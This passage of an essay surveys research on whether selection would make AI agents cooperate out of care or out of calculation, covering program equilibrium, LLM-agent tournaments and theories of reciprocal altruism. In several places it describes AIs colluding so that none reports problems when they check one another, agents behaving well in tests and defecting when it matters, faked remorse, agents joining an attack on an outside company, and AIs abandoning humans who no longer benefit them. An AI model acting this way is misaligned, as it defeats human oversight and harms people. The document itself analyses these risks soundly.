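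Across runs, cooperation required more transparency when the programs were more cautious. When they had to be 80% sure that they faced a program they would cooperate with, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. When they had to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on the programs' behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on their code. Programs that had to be certain cooperated only at full transparency.

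These simulations address a weakness of reciprocity, which can keep cooperation going but often fails to start it. With full transparency, every sampled population ended up cooperating, whatever mix of the eight programs it started from. With ten programs, 97.5% did. But the experimenters chose the programs, and the model leaves out random drift. In most runs, unconditional cooperators survived alongside the version of FairBot, so drift might later have made them common enough for defectors to invade.

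Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger and call it collusion. Developers may ask AIs to check one another's work, and AIs that can read each other could agree not to report problems.

They also prove that partial information about an opponent's program may not help. If each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, and players don't choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without readable programs. In the donation game, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent without looking inside it can fail in this way, because an agent that can tell a test from a real encounter can behave well in every test and defect when it matters. Oesterheld's program has the same problem if its opponent can tell when it is in a simulation.

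### From short programs to neural networks

Verification is most practical today for short programs whose code everyone can see. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which can inspect one another. Language models that play games by submitting programs can also read each other's programs, but they can't inspect the models that wrote them.

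An agent verifying a neural network would first have to know that the weights it inspected were the ones running. It would also need to see the instructions, memory and tools that affect what the network does, and be sure that nobody would change any of these after the check. Digital fingerprints can show that two agents use identical weights, which is enough for something like CliqueBot but not for cooperation between different models.

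The hardest part is predicting behaviour from the weights. FairBot can search for a proof because its opponent's code contains an explicit rule about when to cooperate. A large language model's tendency to keep promises is spread across billions of weights, and nobody can yet read it from them reliably. A rival's weights are therefore much less useful than the source code of a short program.

Duclaux and colleagues write that much remains to be done to bridge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks. Even for twelve programs, most of them only a few lines long, it took about two months and 159,000 lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking program, to settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings. Language models wrote most of the code, and most of it established general results that could be reused for other programs. The researchers hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study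 of what happens inside neural networks, will identify features of a model that other agents can use to predict its behaviour.

Critch and colleagues are more hopeful that formal proofs may be unnecessary. They think the results could apply to any agent that can reason about numbers and programs, derive new beliefs from old ones, and reason about how much work each derivation takes. They also describe a probabilistic version of FairBot, which cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q. When two of these with q = 0.9 play each other, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

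But that version still relies on proofs, which cannot mislead the agent if the proof system is sound. An agent that judged others by inspecting their weights, without a proof, could make mistakes, and rivals could train their models to look trustworthy to it. It would need a way to tell models that will cooperate from models that only appear likely to.

Verification also affects which agents benefit from cooperation. FairBot defects against any program it cannot analyse, including one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it rewards programs for being easy to understand. Humans would be among the hardest agents to analyse, since nobody can produce a person's source code.

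## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers wrote FairBot and PrudentBot by hand, but language models can now write programs like these. Several groups have also run competitions among populations of language-model agents in which the more successful agents multiply. These experiments show how the conditions for cooperation apply to agents that already know a lot about people.

### Programs that language models write

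In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the programs when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

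They then made agents play in pairs. Each agent ran on the model Kimi K2 and wrote a Python program that played ten rounds for it. Each pair did this ten times, and before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. Some agents had instructions simply to earn as much as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third type to deceive whenever it helped.

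One of the two games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with its usual payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 whenever its opponent takes a coin of that colour.

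Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the payoffs over ten runs and used the replicator equation to calculate which type of agent would spread, without having any agents reproduce. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoffs took over from any starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, and Tennenholtz's theorem allows for both outcomes.

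The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first of the ten attempts, and later relied mainly on the opponent's past behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, so ordinary reciprocity may explain much of the cooperation.

### Selection between aggressive and cooperative agents

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, simulated births and deaths. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and told them to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 strategies per attitude.

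Each population had 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. At every step, each player met every other for 1,000 rounds, using a strategy picked at random from those written for its attitude. One player then produced a clone, which inherited only that player's attitude and replaced a randomly chosen player. Players with higher total payoffs were more likely to produce the clone. The process continued until all 12 players had the same attitude, and the experimenters ran it 100 times for each condition.

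If attitude made no difference, aggressive players who started as 4 of the 12 would take over in a third of runs. With the plainest prompt, they took over in 14% of runs for ChatGPT and 4% for Claude. The payoffs explain ChatGPT's result. In the starting population, aggressive players averaged 2.08 per round and cooperative players averaged 2.47, because cooperators did well with one another. When aggressive players started as 8 of the 12, all three types averaged 1.94, and aggressive players took over in 66% of runs, close to their starting share of 67%.

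Zúñiga Bolívar (2026, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using 500 runs per condition. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players, as a range across combinations of model and prompt. In the conditions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

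| Aggressive players at the start | Errors | Expected by chance | Models in the 2025 study | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression or was neutral in every case. Errors removed much of the cooperators' advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help hide aggressive players, because a partner cannot tell whether a defection was deliberate. Among the newer models, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote aggressive strategies that clearly did better than chance, with 77% in its worst case. The other results above chance exceed it by little enough to be luck.

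This is fairly good evidence that selection between these prompts usually favours cooperation when the same two players meet many times. However, the models were biased toward cooperation before any selection. Strategies they wrote as "neutral" behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic scientists, so the experimenters had to change the setting to commercial engineering. Willis and colleagues suspect that the bias came from fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model to fit human values.

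Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy generally reduced the cooperators' advantage, because the aggressive strategies improved more. Agents that are bad at exploiting others may therefore get better at it with practice.

### When cooperation stops paying

In those experiments the models wrote a strategy once and a program carried it out. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the models chose every move. The main tournaments had 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and of two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and then the number of agents of each type grew or shrank according to the square of that type's score relative to the average. Agents passed on their identity as a particular strategy or model.

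The experimenters varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With the traditional payoffs, the reasoning behind Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity implies that tit-for-tat resists constant defectors only if the chance of another round is above 1/2. In theory, cooperation can therefore last when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

Using the more advanced models, the tournaments turned out like this:

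| Chance that a match ends after each round | Google's model: moves on which it cooperated | OpenAI's model: moves on which it cooperated | Google's agents, start to end | OpenAI's agents, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |

The third tournament is the clearest experimental example of selection removing a tendency to cooperate. OpenAI's model was told to maximise its score, but it cooperated most where cooperation was least rewarded, and it was extinct by the third phase. The survivors included eight players that defect first and then copy their partner.

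Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. The difference between 2% and 96% is so large that luck probably doesn't explain the extinction, but the increase from two OpenAI agents to three is too small to be evidence of anything.

In another tournament, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played one another, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a player that moved at random. Matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. All three models cooperated on more than 92% of moves and survived. Even Google's model, the most ruthless in the other tournaments, cooperated when its partners were likely to retaliate and matches were likely to continue. This fits Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity and suggests that the models would stop cooperating if the condition no longer held.

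### Anonymous groups and reputations

Retaliation is harder in a large group, where withholding help from one defector means withholding it from everybody. The experiment with 512 users by Willis and colleagues shows how much this matters. The agents learned only how many members of their group had cooperated in the previous round, not who had defected.

The users differed in attitude and in which of three models they ran. In every generation, each user compared payoffs with one random user and could copy that user's set-up. The chance of copying was 50% if the payoffs were equal and at most 73%, so selection was moderate. Each trait also had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. The experimenters ran the process for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size.

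The experiments used three games. In the Public Goods Game, a fund doubles the members' contributions and divides them equally. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the Common Pool Resource game, members take from a stock that grows back unless they take too much. The table gives payoffs as percentages, where 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% is the highest.

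| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods Game | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective Risk Dilemma | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common Pool Resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the first game, group size changes the incentive to contribute. A member who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another, so groups full of collective users can sometimes outperform the others.

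Zúñiga Bolívar notes a tension between these results and the cooperative bias in populations of 12, and leaves open whether the number of agents or the method of selection explains it. The difference between the games may be a better explanation. Two players who meet for 1,000 rounds can respond to each other's defections, unlike anonymous members of a large group, so theories of reciprocity predict both results.

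Reputation might allow larger groups to cooperate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language-model agents would develop norms of indirect reciprocity over many generations of a donation game. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. But in Zúñiga Bolívar's own experiment, a newer OpenAI model was the most cooperative of the four tested. The games differ, so the comparison is loose, but a company's models may not behave the same way from one version to the next.

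*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) isolates the effect of reputation more strictly. Agents are paired at random for a donation game and never meet the same partner twice, but they can gossip publicly about what others did. Reputation is therefore the only reason a self-interested agent could have to help.

### Simulated moral types

The experiments so far compared attitudes such as "aggressive" and "cooperative", from which we can infer little about morality. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) gave their agents rewards modelled on moral theories. A utilitarian agent's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. An agent modelled on duty-based ethics lost points if it defected against a player that had just cooperated, and a "kind" agent gained points for cooperating. Selfish agents were rewarded only with their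 own payoffs, and some agents had antisocial rewards.

Sixteen agents learned over 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the others' most recent moves, chose a partner and played one round. Some types of moral agent led selfish agents to cooperate more. But agents did not die or reproduce, and their rewards never changed, so the selfish agents learned to act differently but kept their selfish goals.

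Zhou and colleagues added reproduction and death to their simulated hunter-gatherer society, which ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Agents gathered plants, hunted together, shared food, talked, robbed, fought and had children. Each run started with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Universal agents helped everyone and harmed no one, even when others exploited them. Reciprocal agents helped those who treated others well, kin-focused agents helped only their families, and selfish agents helped nobody.

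Each run of the society lasted 80 time steps. The experimenters did eight runs under normal conditions and four under each of three variations. The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members at the end. More than one type could survive a run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
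| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in 4 of the 20 runs and universal agents in 12. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to hunting, which is safer and more successful in a team, and partly to selfish agents attacking one another as rivals. But under normal conditions, selfish agents survived exactly as often as reciprocal ones, so their conclusion that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness in every setting is too strong.

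The selfish agents failed partly because of how the experimenters defined them. Selfish agents had children but never fed them, and newborns usually needed food from their parents to live. An agent that cared only for itself and its children would count as kin-focused, and this type survived most often under normal conditions. Zhou and colleagues observed kin-focused agents benefiting from the group's work while spending their surplus on their own families. So despite its apparent support for morality, the simulation also rewarded something close to the family favouritism that kin selection predicts.

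The results are more encouraging when moral types are hidden. Universal agents survived all four of these runs, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to nobody mistaking them for enemies, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged possible partners. When types were visible, universal agents survived only half the runs. This fits the point about PrudentBot, that verification can put unconditional helpers at a disadvantage. But four runs are very few, and when a population starts with only two agents of each type, one unlucky hunt can determine whether a type survives.

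### Guilt as a strategy

Another way to make agents behave morally is to give them something like a moral emotion. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* describes an experiment by Theodor Cimpeanu, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, and colleagues. In it, 900 software agents, far simpler than language models, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent had one of six strategies and could copy a neighbour's strategy after each turn, with a probability that depended on the neighbours' scores.

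"Guilt" in this experiment means that an agent gives up points after defecting until it cooperates again. In the most successful strategy, an agent gave up points only if it learned that its partner also did so after defecting. This condition prevented guiltless agents from taking advantage of it. The strategy became dominant in many simulations, especially when the penalty was small and agents interacted only with their neighbours. When it became dominant, most interactions became cooperative.

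The experimenters put guilt into the population at the start, so they tested whether it could survive and spread, not how it might first appear. The result also depends on agents being able to see that their partners really give something up when they feel guilty. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who was not involved, points out that a present-day chatbot can apologise without losing anything, and that a misaligned AI might fake remorse and then offend again. An AI's guilt would therefore have to involve a real loss that others can see, which brings back the problem of verification.

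### What the designs can show

Selection in these experiments acted on something people had written or chosen. The table shows what agents passed on and whether anything new could appear.

| Study | What agents passed on | Length | New variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | An attitude in a prompt | Until one attitude was left | None |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude in a prompt | Until one attitude was left | None |
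| Payne and Alloui-Cros | A model or a fixed strategy | Five phases | None, except a random player that returned in one tournament |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | A choice of model and attitude | 2,000 generations | Random switches among six combinations |
| Zhou and colleagues | A moral type in a prompt | 80 time steps | None |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | A goal in a prompt | Calculated from average payoffs | None |

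None of these studies changed a model's weights in response to success. They can show which of several existing dispositions would spread in a particular game, which is relevant to the first step of the inference, that competition selects cooperators. The second step requires selection to create kindness in agents that lacked it, and these studies cannot show that.

Other experiments have applied selection to the agents' own networks. Waibel and colleagues evolved robots that passed on their connection settings and had no human writing to learn from, but the robots had only about a dozen artificial neurons. *Self-Replicating Language Models* describes language models evolving, but they were selected for skill at copying.

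The models in the table were trained on a vast amount of human writing, including advice about friendship and decades of research on tit-for-tat. When Willis and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a trade negotiation, the models still recognised its structure and used strategies from game theory. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models did not just repeat their training data, because the matches ended at random and the published literature had no games between language models. They also collected nearly 32,000 of the models' written reasons for their moves, and those in a sample often discussed how long the match might last and what the opponent was doing. This is reasonable evidence that the models worked out their moves during play. It doesn't show where their willingness to cooperate came from, since a model can reason afresh about every match and still have learned from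 human writing that cooperation is good.

These experiments are a fair test of Millidge's second suggestion, that AIs could inherit human values from text and keep them if cooperation is advantageous. The results support it for pairs of agents that expect to keep meeting, but count against it for brief encounters and large anonymous groups. They provide little evidence about his first suggestion, that competition would produce such values by itself.

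Short runs without mutation also cannot show whether cooperation would last. In García and van Veelen's simulations, cooperation collapsed after unconditional cooperators became common by chance and new defectors appeared. An experiment that stops as soon as one attitude takes over cannot detect such a collapse, and neither can a tournament of five phases. The experiment with 2,000 generations ran much longer, but its users could switch only among three models and two attitudes, so no new way of cooperating or cheating could arise.

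A more informative experiment would start with agents of no particular moral type, retrain their weights according to their success, and continue long after cooperation first became common. This would be expensive with large models. The experimenters would also have to use models trained without human moral examples, or at least compare models with different amounts of moral training, to separate the effects of selection from what the models had already learned in training.

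These experiments also leave out anyone who has nothing to offer. Every agent in the games could help or harm its partners, and even the weakest hunter could join a hunt. None of the studies included humans whom the agents could ignore without loss, so high rates of cooperation among agents don't establish how they would treat outsiders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents under test had joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. This was not an evolutionary experiment, but it is an example of agents cooperating with one another without regard for outsiders.

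## Whether selected cooperation would be care or calculation

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected their models' reasons for each move, which often referred to how long the match might last. People don't usually consider that before helping a friend. But a cooperator's score is the same whatever its motive, so tournaments cannot show whether selection would favour care or calculation. The motive matters when cooperating no longer benefits the cooperator, for example if AIs no longer need humans.

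### Ends, means and habits

A comment on Millidge's talk, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, separates two questions. The first is whether an agent cares about friendship for its own sake or is friendly only as a means to something else. The second is whether an agent that uses friendliness as a means works out each time whether it is useful, or worked this out long ago and now acts from habit.

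Suppose a calculating AI, a habitual AI and a caring AI have each been sharing computing power with a partner that always returned the favour, and the partner then loses everything it had to offer. The calculating AI stops sharing at once. The habitual AI stops when it notices that sharing no longer benefits it. The caring AI still has its original reason to share, which was concern for the partner.

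The commenter thinks habit gives little protection against betrayal, because people drop habits easily. The commenter used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched after a suggestion and a little thought. Someone who has walked the same way for decades walks differently in high heels. This takes no special intelligence, since everyone follows thousands of rules of thumb and makes exceptions when circumstances change. The commenter concludes that a calculating agent would betray its allies as soon as it stood to gain, and a habitual agent would do so once the idea occurred to it. The commenter regards neither as a real friend.

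The commenter considers caring for its own sake much more robust, because evolution produced it and individuals can't simply decide to stop. *Social drives 1*, a forum post on sympathy, similarly describes the brain as having dozens of innate drives, and is part of an attempt to work out how the social ones operate. Hunger shows how persistent such drives can be. The taste for sweetness evolved because sweet food provided energy, but people still enjoy a sweetener they know has no calories.

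A caring agent can also refuse to help, but not because the other party cannot repay it. A simple model of care is a weight α that an agent puts on someone else's benefit b, so that it helps at a cost c whenever αb > c, even if it expects nothing back. With b = 3 and α = 0.5, it would help at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 2. A calculating agent has an α of zero and counts only future returns, so it may refuse because the other party cannot repay it.

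### Whether limited computation produces values

The objection also applies to Millidge's account of values as general rules for agents that cannot work out every case. Limited computation explains why an agent would follow a rule, but not why it would come to care about the rule for its own sake.

Suppose an agent could cheat undetected in one dealing out of every 100, and would gain 30 by doing so. Checking every dealing for such a chance would gain it 0.3 per dealing on average. If the computing for each check lowers its payoff by 0.5, the agent does better by never checking and never cheating. If computing then becomes ten times more efficient, each check lowers its payoff by only 0.05, and the agent does better by looking for chances to cheat. An agent that valued honesty for its own sake would have no reason to change its behavior.

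If the objection is right, agents could drop their rules without the enormous computing power that Millidge imagines, because even people of ordinary intelligence abandon rules that no longer benefit them.

His account could still hold if something prevented agents from revising their rules. In humans, genes partly do this by shaping our drives before we can think about them. The closest counterpart in an AI is its weights, which are set by training and which a deployed model cannot normally rewrite by thinking. If agents competed over many rounds of retraining and those with helpful dispositions did best, a friendly drive could become as hard to reason away as hunger.

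But retraining could also produce a model that is very good at predicting when friendliness is to its advantage. A developer who rewarded only behaviour might not be able to tell the two models apart. An AI that designs its own successors could also leave out a drive that no longer helped it. If it valued friendliness for its own sake, it would have a reason to keep it, so care could help preserve itself once something had produced it. Another reader of the talk made a similar point about the order of events, arguing that people cooperate because they already value friendship, rather than coming to value friendship because competition led them to cooperate.

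Human values may also fall between care and calculation. An experienced Go player finds certain moves elegant. The feeling seems to be about the moves themselves, but it comes from experience and would presumably change if elegant moves kept losing. If friendship works like this, it would survive a bad week but perhaps not a permanent change in circumstances.

### Why humans have feelings about cooperation

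If calculation can sustain cooperation, it is not obvious why humans evolved feelings. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, guilt and moral anger regulate the exchange of favours. Gratitude prompts people to return help, anger deters cheating, and guilt leads a cheat to make amends before others abandon him.

A cheat could also make amends because he had calculated that it would benefit him. Trivers thought others should distrust him, because the same calculation might lead him to cheat again when he was unlikely to be caught. So feelings benefit people partly because others prefer partners who have them. This may be one reason why human reciprocity is more complex than tit-for-tat, as Quillien (2023) observes.

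The economist Robert Frank generalized the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), which treats emotions as commitments. Suppose a thief steals a bicycle worth 200, and recovering it would take 300 worth of effort. A calculating owner lets it go, and thieves who know this will rob him. An owner known for his temper would go after the thief and lose 100 on balance, so thieves leave him alone. Love can likewise commit people to a partner even when someone better comes along.

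For this to work, others must be able to recognise the emotion, and it must be hard to fake. Imagine a population of mostly sincere people who play a single round of the donation game and help only those they judge to be sincere. Let s be the chance that a judgement is correct. A sincere person both gives and receives help with probability s and so averages s(b − c), while a faker averages b(1 − s). Sincerity does better if

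s > b/(2b − c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, judgements of sincerity must be right more than 60% of the time for sincere people to do better than fakers. With guesswork, which is right 50% of the time, a sincere person averages 1 and a faker averages 1.5.

People may not be this good at judging strangers. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had groups of three students talk before playing one-round prisoner's dilemmas with each other. The students then guessed what the others had done, as did people who watched videos of the conversations. Only viewers who had not known that a game would follow came close to beating chance. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* is more favourable to Frank, but its raters expected 58.7% of players to cooperate in the first round, when 74.5% did.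 Frank's mechanism therefore probably works better among people who know each other well than among strangers.

Sober and Wilson's *Unto Others* makes an argument about parental care that doesn't depend on anyone reading motives. Parents need to notice when a child is in trouble and help. One parent might want the child to be well. Another might want only its own pleasure and freedom from pain, and help because the child's distress upsets it. The second parent's motive requires an extra step, since it must become upset enough to act and must see helping as a better way to feel good than walking out of earshot.

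Suppose each link between a child's need and a parent's help works 95% of the time. The caring parent, who depends on one link, fails in 5 emergencies out of 100, and the self-interested parent, who depends on two, fails in about 10. Sober and Wilson conclude that evolution probably gave parents direct concern for their children, perhaps alongside selfish motives.

How much this matters depends on how often the extra link fails. If it fails only once in 10,000 emergencies, a self-interested parent does almost as well as a caring one. A capable AI might calculate that reliably, so the argument is weaker for AIs than for animals, though a rival could still persuade a calculating AI that helping no longer served its goals. The argument also applies only where another's welfare directly affects the agent's own success, as a child's welfare affects a parent's. For AIs, the natural counterparts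 to children are copies and successors, not strangers.

### The envelope game

Harvard Gazette's *Playing the ‘envelope game’* (2015) contrasts Mother Teresa, whom people regard as a near saint, with the actor Sean Penn, whom many mocked for bringing a publicist and a photographer when he went to help victims of Hurricane Katrina. Someone who receives help might be expected to care only about the help. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain the concern with motives using a game based on Trivers's idea. Each round has four stages:

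1. Chance puts a temptation in an envelope. It is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p.
2. Ann decides whether to open the envelope and see how much she could gain by defecting.
3. Ann cooperates or defects.
4. Bob, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability w.

When Ann cooperates, she gets a and Bob gets b. When she defects, she gets L if the temptation is low or H if it is high, and Bob gets a negative payoff d. Both L and H are larger than a, and the temptation is low with probability p, which is greater than one half. Defection hurts Bob so much that pb + (1 − p)d is negative, which means he would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

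Here is a case with invented numbers. Let a = 1, b = 1, L = 2, H = 30 and d = −20, with p = 0.9 and w = 0.9. The table gives each player's average total:

| Ann's strategy | Bob leaves if Ann looks | Bob leaves only if Ann defects |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks, always cooperates | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann 10, Bob 10 |
| Looks, always cooperates | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 10, Bob 10 |
| Looks, cooperates only if the temptation is low | Ann 3.9, Bob −1.1 | Ann 20.5, Bob −5.8 |
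| Always defects | Ann 4.8, Bob −20 | Ann 4.8, Bob −20 |

If Bob reacts only to defection, Ann does best by opening every envelope and waiting for the one that contains 30. If Bob leaves as soon as she looks, she does best by never looking. Looking would cost her the partnership, so she might as well defect in the same round, and this brings 4.8 on average. Cooperation without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

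a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H

which holds here because 10 is greater than 4.8. For Ann to look and still cooperate every time, a/(1 − w) would have to be at least H, and 10 is much less than 30. By not looking, Ann faces only the average temptation instead of the largest one.

Bob gains 10 from a partner who never checks the temptation and loses 5.8 with one who checks and waits, even though both might cooperate for many rounds before they behave differently. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) offers evidence that Bob's worry about partners who check is justified. Contestants on a television game show, who knew how much money was at stake, cooperated less when the stakes were larger.

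If H is 8, Bob has no reason to mind Ann looking, because she would do better by staying than by taking the largest temptation. He would also accept her looking if he lost 5 instead of 20 when she defected, because he would still gain an average of 0.4 a round from dealing with an opportunist. If w falls to 0.7, Ann's total from cooperating is 3.3, which is less than the average temptation, so cooperation fails whether she looks or not.

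Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations whose strategies spread according to their payoffs, using 10,000 random starting mixes for each of 50 values of a. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking, and others on constant defection, which is always an equilibrium if every Bob leaves immediately.

Cooperation without looking also requires enough Bobs who leave when Ann looks. In the numerical example, if fewer than about 63% of Bobs leave when she looks, an Ann who looks and waits for a high temptation to defect earns more than a loyal Ann. When no Ann looks, Bobs who watch for looking do no better than those who don't, so in a finite population their share could fall below 63% by chance. Occasional opportunists counteract this, because a Bob who leaves at the first look loses 1.1 to them, while a Bob who waits for a defection loses 5.8.

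The players need not meet repeatedly if Bob can refuse to deal with Ann. In Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak's *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (2015), Bob decides whether to leave after seeing whether Ann looks at the temptation, but before she cooperates or defects. Ann gains more by cooperating than by defecting when the temptation is low. Suppose she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 or 7 by defecting, while Bob gets 1 if she cooperates and −19 if she defects at a high temptation. Ann then cooperates without looking when the chance of a low temptation is between 83% and 95%. Below 83%, the average temptation exceeds 2, so an Ann who hasn't looked would defect, and Bob leaves. At 95% or above, high temptations are so rare that Bob accepts a partner who looks.

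Simulations also show that cooperation without looking can emerge when players copy more successful ones, even if the populations start with Anns who defect without looking and Bobs who always leave.

### How close this comes to care

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because people who think only about the benefit to others win more trust, and that trust can be worth more than the temptations they ignore. The researchers also use their model to explain why friends don't keep track of favours. In experiments they cite, people cooperated more with strangers who had just given them a gift, but a gift from a friend had no such effect. People also took offence when close friends repaid a kindness immediately.

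The game rewards Ann equally for not weighing what she would lose by cooperating, whether she is devoted to Bob, follows a rigid rule, or lacks curiosity. So the model explains why selection might favour steady cooperation, and affection is one way of producing it.

Hoffman and colleagues also point out that, on their account, a single temptation should not end love, but a lasting change in a person's alternatives could, as when someone becomes unexpectedly successful. In the numerical example, Ann ignores an envelope containing 30. But if the value of each round with Bob falls permanently from 1 to 0.4, staying is worth 4 to her, less than the average temptation of 4.8, and she leaves. An AI that outgrew its partners would likewise gain more by leaving than by staying.

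Selected loyalty therefore falls somewhere between habit and care. An agent with it would resist temptations that a calculating or habitual agent would give in to, but selection would stop favouring this loyalty once the relationship as a whole no longer benefited the agent. Care for its own sake could last longer, but it would put the agents that had it at a disadvantage.

### Agents whose minds others can read

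Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while appearing not to. They consider this more realistic than Frank's assumption that people in love cannot defect tomorrow, since evolution could have produced people who love today and leave tomorrow. Their own assumption holds at least partly for humans, because deliberation takes time, enlarges the pupils and raises the heart rate. In one experiment they cite, people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet immediately than of someone who hesitated before returning it.

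A software agent could check whether a temptation was worth taking in a few milliseconds, with no outward sign. Partners who saw only its behaviour could not tell calculation from loyalty until it betrayed them. If they could read its internal states, they could see it checking, and faking sincerity would be much harder. In the earlier donation game, sincere agents did better than fakers only if judgements of sincerity were right more than 60% of the time. At 99% accuracy, a sincere agent would get a payoff of 1.98 and a faker 0.03. Agents that could read each other's internal states could therefore reward sincere loyalty far more reliably than humans can by reading faces.

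But agents that could read one another would also have less need for loyalty. As in program equilibrium, Ann could show Bob code that commits her to cooperate, and both would get the same 10 as before. Bob would not need to know why she had made that commitment.

A verified contract could leave both players better off than loyalty would. When the envelope contains 30, Ann gains 30 by defecting and Bob loses 20, so their combined payoff is 10, compared with 2 if she cooperated. The contract could let Ann look, defect only when the temptation is high, and pay Bob 25 each time she defects. Each would then get 5 in those rounds and 1 in the others, for an average total of 14 instead of the 10 they would each get if Ann loyally refused to look. This works only if payments are possible and the temptation is worth more than the harm. Under those conditions, selection would favour agents that calculate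 openly over agents that are blindly loyal.

Care would still be useful where contracts have gaps. Suppose a contract binds Ann in a share q of situations and she harms Bob in all the others. With the same payoffs, Bob gains from the contract only if q − 20(1 − q) is positive, so the contract must cover more than 95% of situations. If it covers less, he needs a partner who wants him to do well and so would treat him well even in situations nobody foresaw.

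The agents could try adding a general clause that commits Ann to do whatever is best for Bob in any case the contract doesn't mention. An AI that reliably followed this clause would have something close to Bob's good as a goal, at least until the contract ended. The game can't show whether the AI would also feel anything for him.

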